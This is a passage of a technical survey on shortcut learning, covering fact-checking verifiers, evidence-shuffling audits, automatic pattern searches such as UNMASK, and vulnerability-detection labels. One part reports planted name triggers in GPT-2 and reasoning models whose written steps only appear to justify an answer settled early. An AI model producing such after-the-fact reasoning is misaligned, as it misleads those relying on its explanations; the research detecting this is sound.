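Changing a number puts the error in the most noticeable part of the claim. According to *When Verification Fails*, a model can then succeed by checking only that part, which the paper calls salient-constraint checking. Suppose the evidence shows that the Harrow bridge carried 4,000 vehicles a day and another bridge carried 6,000. The claim "The Harrow bridge carried 4,000 vehicles a day, more than any other crossing" contains the correct number but a false comparison, so a model that checks only the number will accept it.

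To make such claims, the researchers built a graph for each true claim. Its lowest layer contains facts stated directly in the evidence, and the layers above combine them into conclusions. They altered one conclusion and kept all the direct facts. GPT-5-mini carried out the construction, and people removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true. This left about 200 false claims for each of three datasets, which cover clinical trials, scientific tables and charts.

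All eight commercial models rejected fewer of these claims than of the ordinary false ones. The table gives the results for clinical trials and charts.

| Model | Ordinary false claims rejected (trials / charts) | New false claims rejected (trials / charts) | True claims accepted (trials / charts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% / 92.5% | 88.7% / 87.7% | 80.2% / 55.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% / 87.3% | 73.9% / 60.6% | 86.1% / 75.6% |
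| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% / 94.8% | 86.2% / 83.1% | 75.7% / 52.6% |

The last column matters because a model can reject more false claims by rejecting more claims of every kind. When the researchers told Gemini to apply a stricter standard, it rejected more of the new false claims but accepted fewer true ones, which brought its results closer to Claude's. They conclude that the two models differ mainly in how readily they accept a claim.

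Some of the failures may not come from a shortcut. A model that tries to check the whole claim and fails would make the same mistakes as one that checks only the obvious part. Listing the relevant facts for the models did not consistently help, but also explaining how those facts combine did. *When Verification Fails* interprets this as a sign that the models have difficulty combining facts.

### Shuffling the evidence

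Like Elazar and colleagues, Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, replaces a text with one from another example, in this case to audit benchmarks with weak labels. The audit keeps each claim and its label in place, shuffles the evidence among the examples, and measures

ΔEvi = accuracy with the original evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence.

The reported results are averages over eight shuffles. A model that ignores the evidence has a ΔEvi of zero, while a large positive value means its accuracy depends on which evidence it receives.

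Shao combines this with a check of the metadata, such as the type of question. A simple predictor gives the most common label for each kind of metadata, and its accuracy is divided by that of the full model:

MPDS = accuracy from metadata / accuracy of the full model.

A high MPDS is a warning, but a moderate one does not show that the evidence matters. Shao built an artificial question-answering task with an MPDS of 0.643 and a ΔEvi of zero, meaning that metadata alone could not match the full model, yet the evidence made no difference. None of the natural benchmarks in the audit showed this combination. MPDS can also hide differences in difficulty, because it is the same when the metadata-only and full models both score 50% as when they both score 80%.

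The drops in accuracy on three real datasets were:

| Dataset | Simple word-frequency model | BERT | Other pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −0.010 | 0.367 | 0.256 to 0.295 |
| FEVER | 0.13 | 0.681 | 0.634 to 0.658 |
| Reconstructed HotpotQA | near zero | at most 0.002 | at most 0.002 |

BERT's result shows that SNLI labels do depend on the premise, although the first column alone would suggest otherwise. The simple model is a linear classifier and cannot easily represent how words in the two texts relate. The premise alone is also almost useless in SNLI, where SciBERT scored 33.7% with only the premise and 59.8% with only the hypothesis. A weak model may therefore show no drop even when the task requires both texts. Shao recommends repeating any near-zero result with stronger models.

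Stronger models still showed a near-zero drop on HotpotQA, but label imbalance is another explanation for that result. HotpotQA is a question-answering dataset, and Shao created new labels for it with a rule based on the question type, the answer type and the number of supporting facts. The rule gave 578 of the 600 test examples the same label, so a model that always predicts that label is right 96.3% of the time, with or without the correct evidence. Accuracy with the question alone was 97.5%. The near-zero drop therefore shows that these models did not need the evidence to score well, but not how they would behave on a balanced set. Shao treats it as a warning and not as proof that the labels are independent of the evidence.

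### What a large drop can mean

FEVER's large drop is less reassuring than it looks. Shuffling usually changes the correct answer, because NEI is right for nearly every shuffled pair, but the audit still scores the model against the old label. A perfect verifier would therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

A model that only notices the change of topic would also abstain on shuffled evidence. Shao's FEVER model abstained on 1,980 to 1,994 of 2,000 examples in each shuffle. Abstaining was sensible, but earlier experiments showed that a model can easily learn to recognise random evidence without learning to judge related evidence.

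An invented test set has equal numbers of supported, refuted and NEI pairs, and all its NEI evidence is off-topic. One model answers NEI when the claim and evidence are about different topics. Otherwise, it chooses between "supported" and "refuted" using only the claim's wording, and is right 80% of the time. The table compares this model with a perfect verifier and with a claim-only model that scores 62%, about the same as BERT on FEVER.

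| Model | Original evidence | Shuffled evidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the claim with the evidence | 100% | 33% | 67 points |
| Checks the topic, then uses the claim's wording | 87% | 33% | 53 points |
| Uses only the claim | 62% | 62% | 0 points |

The second model responds strongly to the evidence but never checks whether the evidence supports the claim. This is how FEVER labels can be largely predictable from the claims while models trained on FEVER still depend on the evidence. The shuffling test measures only whether a model reacts to different evidence, and Shao acknowledges that it does not measure how well a model reasons.

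Editing a single fact distinguishes the first two models. If the population in the evidence changes from 86,205 to 91,757, the topic stays the same, so the second model repeats its answer. The FEVER-trained ALBERT changed its answer in 56% of such cases, which suggests it compared some details but missed many others. Replacing the evidence with a similar but wrong passage would also be a stricter test than a random shuffle.

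### When the edit itself is wrong

All of these tests work only if the tester knows how the edit affects the correct answer. With automatic edits, the tester often doesn't. In *AdvERSEM*, GPT-4o checked whether each edited claim still agreed with the original or now contradicted it. Human annotators accepted the resulting label for 23 of 24 edits meant to preserve the original label, but for only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. The sample is small, but the 95% interval for the second rate reaches only about 58%. Dhole and colleagues therefore made a separate hand-checked set.

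Errors on this scale can give the worse model the higher score, as labels from a fixed rule can. If only 40% of the intended reversals are real, a perfect verifier scores 40% on them, while a model that reverses its answer whenever it detects an edit scores 100%.

An edit can also remove information without making the claim false. Aarnes and Setty replace some numbers with "#" symbols and label the results false. A claim with a hidden number is arguably impossible to judge, and GPT-5.4 Pro agreed with this label only 17% of the time. Its average agreement across all the label-changing edits was 74%, or about 87% excluding the hidden-number edits.

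When testers edit the evidence, traces of the original fact may remain. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces every occurrence of an answer in a passage and then screens the result automatically. A translation, a partial name or a fact that the edit left unchanged can still imply the old answer. A model that gives the old answer may then be using the evidence correctly.

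Awkward wording, such as "hardly rejected to be" in one *AdvERSEM* claim, can also cause failures. Real revisions, like most of those in VitaminC, largely avoid this. A tester who doesn't use them can add control edits that are just as noticeable but preserve the label. Aarnes and Setty's results show why these controls are needed. A model trained only on randomly replaced numbers correctly rejected 98% of claims with such replacements. But it accepted only 18% of true claims in which a number had been rewritten as a range that kept the claim true, because it had learned to treat altered numbers as a sign that a claim was false.

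People sometimes disagree about how a model should respond to a mutation. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swap the "high" and "low" reliability labels on sources without changing the evidence text. They think the model may become less confident or request more evidence, but should not change its verdict. Across their tests, the swap changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts of several Qwen3 models.

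Others might want a system to answer NEI when all its sources are unreliable. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" are much harder to justify, so Su and colleagues count them separately. In their main setting, these made up 13% to 40% of the changed verdicts.

The fine-tuning data also contained an obvious artifact, because every claim with a low-reliability source was labelled refuted. After this training, the larger Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 15.0% of confident cases, up from 10.5%. But reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, so the whole increase came from switches to or from NEI. If the model had simply learned that unreliable sources mean "refuted", reversals should have become more common.

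## Automatic searches for shortcuts nobody has named

A mutation test checks only the cue the tester had in mind. If the tester suspects lexical overlap and varies it, the results will reveal little about a model that relies on the length of the evidence or on an odd phrase. Automatic searches look for candidate cues in the training data or inside the model, and some also test whether the model uses the cues they find.

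### Words tied to a labelling rule

When labelling rules produced the training labels, the words that trigger those rules are obvious candidates for shortcuts. *XPASC* compares how much a model relies on words tied to individual rules with how much it relies on words tied to the class as a whole. Its score combines each word's importance to the model with the word's associations in the data.

To measure importance, the method runs the model on a text with and without the word. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of predicted probabilities, then

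importance = Σ *P*(class) × log( *P*(class) / *Q*(class) ),

summed over the classes. This is zero if removing the word changes nothing. For the association, the method takes the strength of the link between the word and the text's class, *C*, and subtracts the strength of the link between the word and the rule that matched the text, *L*. If several rules matched, it adds up the differences. The score is

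XPASC = 1 + average of [ importance × (*C* − *L*) ]

over all words and texts. One version measures *C* and *L* as the logarithm of how much more often the word and the label (or rule) occur together than they would by chance, and sets negative values to zero.

Suppose half of all comments are spam, and 90% of comments containing "subscribe" are spam. Then *C* is log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. A rule that looks for "subscribe" matches every comment containing the word and 10% of all comments, so *L* is log(1/0.1), or 2.30. If removing the word lowers the model's probability of spam from 0.9 to 0.5, the word's importance is 0.37 and it contributes 0.37 × (0.59 − 2.30), or about −0.63. A word with the same importance and the same link to spam, but no link to the rule, contributes +0.22, so a higher score means less reliance on the rules.

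*XPASC* tested the score on four tasks, partly with KnowMAN, which hides the rules from the model more strongly as its setting λ increases. The score rose steadily with λ for spam and film reviews, less regularly for sentences about married couples, and least clearly for sorting questions by type. But relying less on the rules did not always make a model more accurate. On the marriage task, F1 was highest at λ = 0.5 and fell sharply above 1. Data programming had the highest scores on marriages and film reviews but was less accurate than KnowMAN on both.

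In a sentence that mentions "Kate's father and second wife Inger", the most important word was "father" with λ at zero and "wife" with λ at 4. "Father" is tied to a rule that votes against marriage. Such shifts from a misleading word to a suitable one were rare. They occurred in about 267 texts on the marriage task, 12 on spam and 7 among the film reviews, whose training set has nearly 40,000 texts.

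The score cannot reveal a shortcut when each label has only one rule. The class and the rule then cover the same texts, so *C* equals *L* for every word and the score is 1 for any model. The bridge dataset has only one rule per label, and its cue is also not a word.

### Patterns from a grammar

Counts of single words cannot express a pattern such as "the second sentence replaces the subject with its opposite". In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) searched for such patterns by fitting a grammar to each dataset. For sentence pairs, the grammar describes both sentences with a single tree, which aligns words and marks insertions and deletions. They learned the grammar without using the labels, then ranked pieces of the trees by how much information they give about the label.

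In one of the datasets, the subjective sentences come from film reviews and the objective ones from plot summaries, so the source determines the label. The search found phrases that reflect this difference. Sentences containing phrases such as "the film" were subjective 86% of the time, and those containing phrases such as "his wife" were objective 80% of the time. In SNLI, pairs that replaced the subject with an opposite, such as "man" with "woman", were contradictions 91% of the time.

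Friedman and colleagues then edited SNLI examples to see whether BERT used the patterns. In one pair, "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and "The dogs are playing with a ball", they added "white" before "ball". The colours describe different things, so they do not conflict. In 71% of such cases, at least one edit made BERT answer "contradiction" where it had previously answered correctly.

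The method is too slow for long texts. Its running time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64. The researchers kept only pairs whose two lengths had a product below 225. The evidence in SciFact's supported and refuted pairs averages about 265 tokens, so a typical pair would exceed this limit even with a one-word claim.

### Patterns written as code

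*UNMASK*, released in August 2026, uses a language model to propose the patterns. On MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example.
2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description. GPT-4o repairs faulty code, and the program merges duplicates. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.
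3. The program runs every pattern on 5,000 examples. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, and selects the ten best.
4. The program looks at examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the usual one. A pattern remains a suspect if the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does without the pattern.
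5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer.

The third step measures association with an odds ratio. About 53% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, so the odds are 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. About 28% of the other hypotheses are contradictions, and the odds are 0.40. The ratio is about 2.8 (2.86 in the published figures), above the method's minimum of 1.5.

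The last step provides the evidence about the model. For each edited example, the program computes

Δ*p* = probability of the pattern's usual label after the edit − probability before it.

It concludes that the classifier uses the pattern if the average drop is statistically significant and more than 3 percentage points. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
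|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The texts share over half the words of the shorter one | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Premise has "there", "is", "was" or "are", hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
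| Premise has "always", "all" or "every", hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

*UNMASK* confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. Both classifiers had trained on the same data, so counting words in the dataset could not have revealed this difference. The edits can reveal it because they leave the correct label unchanged, so a classifier that judges by meaning should not change its answer.

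BERT may well use the pattern in the last row, although *UNMASK* presents it as proof that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. BERT's average drop of 7.4 points was about as large as for some confirmed patterns. The test had only 27 edited pairs and, by the paper's own calculation for one run, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size.

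### Sentiment and toxic comments

On two sets of film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. It had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 patterns and confirmed none of those 13. Removing the words while preserving the opinion changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average.

This means that BERT did not depend on those particular words when the rest of the review carried the same opinion. It may still use other sentiment words. The experiment used one model and one training run. Retraining BERT against the unconfirmed patterns barely changed its accuracy on the longer reviews, from 92.1% to 91.9%.

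On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, the method confirmed all ten patterns for both classifiers. Several were mentions of religious, ethnic or sexual groups, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults are a reasonable sign of toxicity, so the test shows that the classifier uses them but not that it should ignore them. Deciding whether it should ignore them requires knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein argued about "amazing" in reviews.

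### Retraining with the patterns

Because the patterns are code, the developer can run them on the training set to divide it into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation word. Several retraining methods can use these groups. In one, called product of experts, a small model takes only the patterns as input, and training multiplies its probabilities by the main model's before measuring the error.

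Suppose there are two labels and the main model gives each a probability of 50%. If the patterns give the correct label a probability of 90%, the combined probability is also 90%, so the error is small and the main model learns little from the example. If the patterns give it only 10%, the combined error is large, and the main model learns mostly from that example.

The test set was HANS, a set of NLI pairs with high word overlap, half of which are not entailed. A version of product of experts that also gives extra weight to rare groups raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell by at most 1.2 points.

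BERT was still far from reliable, improving from 1% to only 19% on non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise. A simpler search also achieved much of the gain. With ordinary product of experts, ten words chosen by a basic association statistic gave 60.5% on HANS, compared with 63.8% for the patterns from *UNMASK*, though the 60.5% comes from a single run.

The gains were larger on CivilComments. Retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced groups raised its lowest accuracy on any group from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work had reported 70.1% using hand-labelled groups.

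### The same form as a labelling rule

A pattern in *UNMASK* is a small program that takes an example and returns true or false. A keyword labelling rule does the same, but its purpose is to mark examples to label rather than a cue to distrust. A developer who still has the original labelling rules could therefore use them directly in *UNMASK*'s later steps to test whether the trained model depends on them.

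The rules for building claim–evidence pairs are harder to reuse in this way. A rule such as "pair a sentence with a random passage" describes how to make an example, and code can't directly check whether a finished pair was made that way. The search would have to look for traces of the rule, such as low overlap between the sentence and the passage.

In the bridge dataset, "overlap above 80%" is easy to write as code, and the edit test would work well. An editor could reword the refuted claim as "Each day, 9,000 vehicles used the Harrow bridge after its 1931 opening". The evidence still refutes it, but the overlap falls from 92% to 50%, and the word-counting model switches to "supported".

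However, with its published settings, *UNMASK* would never reach that step. It discards any pattern that covers more than 90% of a label's examples, assuming that the pattern is part of the label's definition. High overlap covers every refuted pair in the bridge dataset, just as the blank evidence field covered every NEI example in Kumar's version of SciFact. The filter is optional, but without it the fourth step would still fail, because that step needs examples that have the pattern and a different label. The method suits the partial correlations that human annotators introduce. For data built by rule, a tester would need to switch off the filter and go directly to the edits.

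### Signals inside the model

Other searches examine how the model computes its answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the reviews. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, each in about 72 of nearly 25,000 reviews. Yet replacing the original name in positive reviews with the "negative" actor's name lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

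To find the parts responsible, they ran the model on a review with the planted name and again with a neutral name. They then copied the output of one component from the second run into the first and measured how the answer changed. The largest effects came from a few attention heads, the components that move information between words. One head in a late layer attended strongly to the planted name and pushed the model towards a label. To check this, they copied only the activity along this route into runs with a neutral name. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones, so other parts of the model also contribute.

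*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that changing a head in this way can show what causes a behaviour, while other ways of interpreting a model only record correlations. Edits are preferable to word counts for the same reason. Eshuijs and colleagues had an easier search, though, because they had planted the names and knew which ones to replace.

In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in language models that write out their reasoning. After each step, they measured how strongly the model already favoured one answer. A model that takes a shortcut should settle on an answer early and then write steps that appear to justify it.

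One experiment used models trained on mathematics questions numbered so that each question's number was its answer. A response counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the number and wrong without it. For Qwen2.5-3B, early commitment ranked a random shortcut response above a random faithful one 87% of the time. The figure was 78% when the prompt gave the right answer and attributed it to a professor, and 64% for the same kind of hint in programming questions. On the numbered questions, the detector's F1 was 0.90, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o judging the written reasoning.

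The researchers used only difficult mathematics questions. The method could raise more false alarms on easy ones, because a model may settle on the answer early without using a shortcut.

### Signals from training

Gradients show how training on an example would change a model's parameters. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses them to trace a weakly supervised model's errors to individual rules. If two of three rules vote "yes" and one votes "no", a majority vote gives a weak label of two-thirds "yes", and each vote accounts for a third of the training error on that example. The method estimates, without retraining, how removing one of those thirds would change the model's error on a particular test example.

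A rule's total influence is the sum of its estimates. On 13 datasets, the method identified wrong votes 9% to 37% better than the alternatives. Two models can make the same mistake because of different rules, even when ordinary tracing leads to the same training example. This method can identify the rule responsible, but not what the model picked up from the text.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, applied a related idea to data in which a shortcut rule determined 70% of the training examples. One task was to decide whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check only whether *a* is at least 5. For each example they computed *A*, the similarity between its gradient and the gradient on a clean validation set, and *R*, the share of its gradient that comes from the final answer and not the reasoning. With their settings, the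 score is

*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5),

and the example's weight in training is exp(−3*S*). If *A* is −0.1 and *R* is 0.8, the score is 0.7 and the weight is only 0.12. The method also alters the gradients of suspicious examples.

On examples where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, average accuracy across three tasks rose from 19% with ordinary training to 88%. The improvement did not come from better detection, since the score detected shortcut examples with an F1 of 0.64, slightly below the 0.69 of a simple filter that removed the examples on which the model was most confident.

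The model also had only about 3 million parameters, and the tasks were artificial. The method used 500 clean validation examples alongside 2,000 training examples, but Cao and colleagues did not report how well ordinary training on those 500 would perform. This omission is important because, in the earlier experiments on clean labels, training directly on the validation examples often matched the elaborate methods.

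### What the searches miss

Every search can find only the kinds of cue it can describe. XPASC considers single words, and *UNMASK* considers only cues that code can check for in the text, which excludes many differences of topic and style. When *UNMASK* applied its search to a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. This result does not show whether the data contained no surface cues or only cues that the code could not express.

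Attributions, which score how much each word contributed to an answer, may not reflect what the model computed. Eshuijs and colleagues cite studies in which different attribution methods gave different explanations for the same input, and in which the methods' success depended on the kind of shortcut and the settings. XPASC removes one word at a time, so it can miss repeated cues. If a comment contains both "subscribe" and "subscribers" and either is enough for the model to call it spam, removing one changes nothing, so both words appear unimportant even though the model relies on them.

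A language model's edits sometimes change the correct label by mistake. A reviewer checked 100 of the edits that *UNMASK* had accepted and found that 94 preserved the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 NLI edits, and these were mostly subtle changes from entailment or contradiction towards neutral, such as replacing "never" with "rarely".

These failures all make a classifier look more reliant on shortcuts. If 10% of the edits really changed the label, a perfect classifier could lose up to 10 points of probability on average, and this drop would be mistaken for a shortcut. The confirmed effects on MultiNLI were only 7 to 15 points. The failures were borderline, though, so the true distortion is probably much smaller. The same edits that were used on BERT also barely changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the patterns, which would be unlikely if bad edits explained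 all of the effects.

Changing one pattern at a time is also hard. One published example edits the hypothesis that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal can be pagodas because "no one" knows how to build in that style. The edit removes four overlapping patterns together, so a change in the prediction could come from any of them. The new version contains "cannot", a negation missing from the code's list of negation words, so the code treats the negation pattern as removed. If the classifier responds to negation in general, this edit would understate its reliance on negation.

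### When one shortcut replaces another

A developer who finds a shortcut will usually try to train the model not to use it, but the model may then rely on another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this on six tasks with two labels each, adding two cues to every dataset. They trained BERT to avoid the first cue and treated the second as unknown to the developer.

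In one task, the model had to tell synonyms from antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The researchers created the known cue by replacing "hate" with "like" in synonym pairs and with "love" in antonym pairs. They created the hidden cue by adding an opening phrase to each sentence, using the same phrase for both sentences in a synonym pair and different phrases in an antonym pair.

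The table shows how often BERT's answer agreed with each cue before and after training that gave less weight to examples with the known cue. A value of 0.5 means BERT did not rely on the cue. The last column gives accuracy on examples with neither cue.

| Task | Known cue | Hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or antonym | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 68% → 67% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100% → 100% |
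| Pronouns that require common sense | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50% → 51% |
| Comparing sums of numbers | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83% → 80% |

The training increased reliance on the hidden cue on every task and hardly improved accuracy without cues, but a developer who checked only the known cue would have considered it a complete success. Product of experts also increased this reliance on all six tasks. A third method, which makes the model less confident on examples with the known cue, increased it on three tasks and slightly reduced it on the other three, so the shift to the hidden cue is not inevitable.

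Removing shortcuts also does not make a hard task learnable. In a second experiment, where the known cue was the only one in the data, BERT stopped using it, but its accuracy on the pronoun task stayed close to 50%. Ravichander and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a larger model, DeBERTa. Their datasets were small and deliberately simple, with strong cues, so the size of the shift in ordinary data is unknown.

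The retraining results in *UNMASK* do not rule this possibility out. On BERT, retraining reduced the effect of removing the confirmed patterns by 52% to 62%, depending on the method, but *UNMASK* measured this only for patterns it had already found. Repeating the whole search on the retrained model could reveal a shift to another cue that the code can express, but would miss a shift to any other kind of cue.

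## Tests on independently labelled data

Unlike edits and searches, a test on independently labelled data does not require choosing a cue first. A model that has learned a labelling rule should do worse on such data, because the new labels do not repeat the rule's mistakes and the new examples lack the patterns the rule introduced into the training data.

A fall in score can have other causes, though. The new dataset usually covers different topics in a different style, and it may define the label differently. The share of each class can also change, which affects F1 even if the model behaves as before. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the flawed functions in a program and wrongly flags 1.5% of the sound ones. Its F1 is 0.69 if 4.5% of the functions are flawed, but 0.62 if only 2.7% are.

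As with SciFact and HealthVer, a good baseline is the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of data from the new dataset. The gap between the two models can still reflect differences in topic as well as shortcuts, so it helps to measure the gap in both directions and to choose datasets that differ as little as possible apart from their labels.

### Code changed by a security fix

A common task in software security is deciding whether a function (a named block of code) contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Most large datasets take their labels from commits (recorded changes to a program) that fixed a vulnerability. The old version of every function changed in such a commit is labelled vulnerable, while the new versions and the unchanged functions are labelled safe.

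The rule fails when a fix also changes functions that were never vulnerable. For example, if a developer fixes a function by adding a parameter, they also have to edit every function that calls it. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets. They found that 39% in BigVul, 47% in Devign and 65% in DiverseVul were actually vulnerable.

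Such figures depend heavily on what the reviewers count as vulnerable. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* that 24% of these labels in Devign were correct, while Risse and Böhme (2023) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* that 68% were.

Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with two stricter labelling rules. The first labels a function vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function. The second requires the official description of the vulnerability to name the function, or to name its file if the commit changed no other function in that file. In their own checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct.

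They then trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on each dataset. The last column of the table shows results on pairs of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and does not flag the fixed one.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 0.68 | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 0.03 | 0.9% |
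| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 0.18 | 2.3% |

Only 0.15 of the fall from 0.68 to 0.03 comes from training on BigVul, since a model trained on PrimeVul reached just 0.18. The remaining 0.50 reflects differences between the tests, so the fall does not by itself show that the model had learned only the old rule. PrimeVul has cleaner labels, a smaller share of vulnerable functions and no copies of training functions in its test set, and its test code is newer than its training code. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also occur in the training set. Neither these copies nor the difference in the share of vulnerable functions (about 4.5% in BigVul and 2.7% in PrimeVul's test set) seems large enough to explain most of the 0.50.

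The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the labelling rule. That would require relabelling BigVul's own test functions and changing nothing else. PrimeVul is not fully independent, since its functions come from BigVul and three other commit-based datasets and are still labelled by rule.

Separate evidence indicates that BigVul contains simple cues. Risse and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone, which ignore the structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published model had 0.96, but only 0.11 on DiverseVul. On Devign its F1 was 0.62, below the 0.65 or so that calling every function vulnerable would give, though its accuracy of 63% was about 11 points higher than always predicting the majority class.

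The researchers also found that all 151 of the truly vulnerable functions in their sample could be identified only with outside context. One function divides by a number that its caller supplies, so it crashes if the number is zero. Nobody can tell from the function alone whether any caller passes zero. A function without its context is therefore a partial input, like a claim without its evidence. Code that looks risky may still be vulnerable more often than other code, so a score above chance doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Risse and colleagues acknowledge having shown only that models could exploit these datasets, not that the published models do.

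### The same function before and after the fix

Risse and Böhme tested six code models with 11 edits that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming parameters or inserting a comment. On average, an edit lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 points and F1 on another dataset, VulDeePecker, by 0.043. Renaming had little effect. Changing the order of the parameters lowered the models' accuracy by 2 to 11 points, and adding a call to an extra function lowered it by 2 to 18.

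Training on edited code recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance when the test used the same edit. When the test used a different edit, the models lost slightly more performance than they did without this training, so they had learned to handle only the edit they were trained on. These results show that the models respond to irrelevant features, but not that those features are linked to the commit rule.

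Risse and Böhme came closer in a second experiment, in which they kept Devign's vulnerable functions and replaced its safe functions with the fixed versions of the vulnerable ones. Only the safe examples differ between the two datasets, so the projects and the share of each class stay almost the same. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

| Trained on | Tested on Devign | Tested on the pairs |
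|---|---|---|
| Devign | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| The pairs | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Training on the other dataset lowered scores by 16 points on the pairs and 10 on Devign. The models trained on Devign must have learned to separate its vulnerable functions from its safe ones partly by features that a fix does not remove, since a change of topic cannot explain these results. Wrong labels remain a problem in both datasets, because many functions labelled vulnerable never had a flaw.

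A model that gives both versions the same answer scores exactly 50%, so the 43.4% accuracy means that these models flagged only the fixed version more often than only the vulnerable one. A model that was more likely to flag longer functions would do this, since fixes usually add code, but the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm that explanation.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, explain how to read such pair tests. A detector that ignores its input and flags each function with probability *p* gets a share

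*p*(1 − *p*)

of the pairs right, and exactly the same share backwards. At *p* = 0.5 this is 25%, and at *p* = 0.9 it is 9%. The number of correct pairs therefore depends partly on how readily a model flags code, but the share right minus the share backwards is zero for any such detector. Ding and colleagues judged GPT-4 no better than guessing, because it got 12.9% of the PrimeVul pairs right and random guessing got 22.7%. But it got only 8.3% backwards, a difference of 4.6 points, so it seems to have detected a little.

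Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on six sets of pairs. The models got between 6% and 25% of the pairs right. Ordinary F1 was almost unrelated to the share of pairs a model got right, and mostly reflected how often the model flagged both versions. The models saw only single functions, without the context that Risse and colleagues found necessary. Newer models have appeared since.

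The pairs also allow a shortcut, because the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the researchers' main set, and always choosing the shorter version as vulnerable would be right that often. To control for this, they selected 564 pairs whose two versions differed in length by less than 5%. A simple classifier that used the models' internal representations ranked the vulnerable version higher in 78% of these pairs (the median across models), compared with 64% for one that used word frequencies.

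The first result suggests that the models' representations contain useful information beyond length. But on 125 pairs where the fix had removed code, the same classifier was right only 55% of the time. It had mostly learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add. The length-matched pairs alone would not have revealed this, because reliance on a cue shows only when the cue favours the wrong answer.

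### Drains in chest X-rays

Hospitals hold large archives of X-rays with written reports, and programs extract labels from the reports. One label is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air gathers between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. The report on a follow-up X-ray may still mention the pneumothorax, so the program gives treated and untreated cases the same label. That label can be correct, but the tube is a sign of treatment rather than disease.

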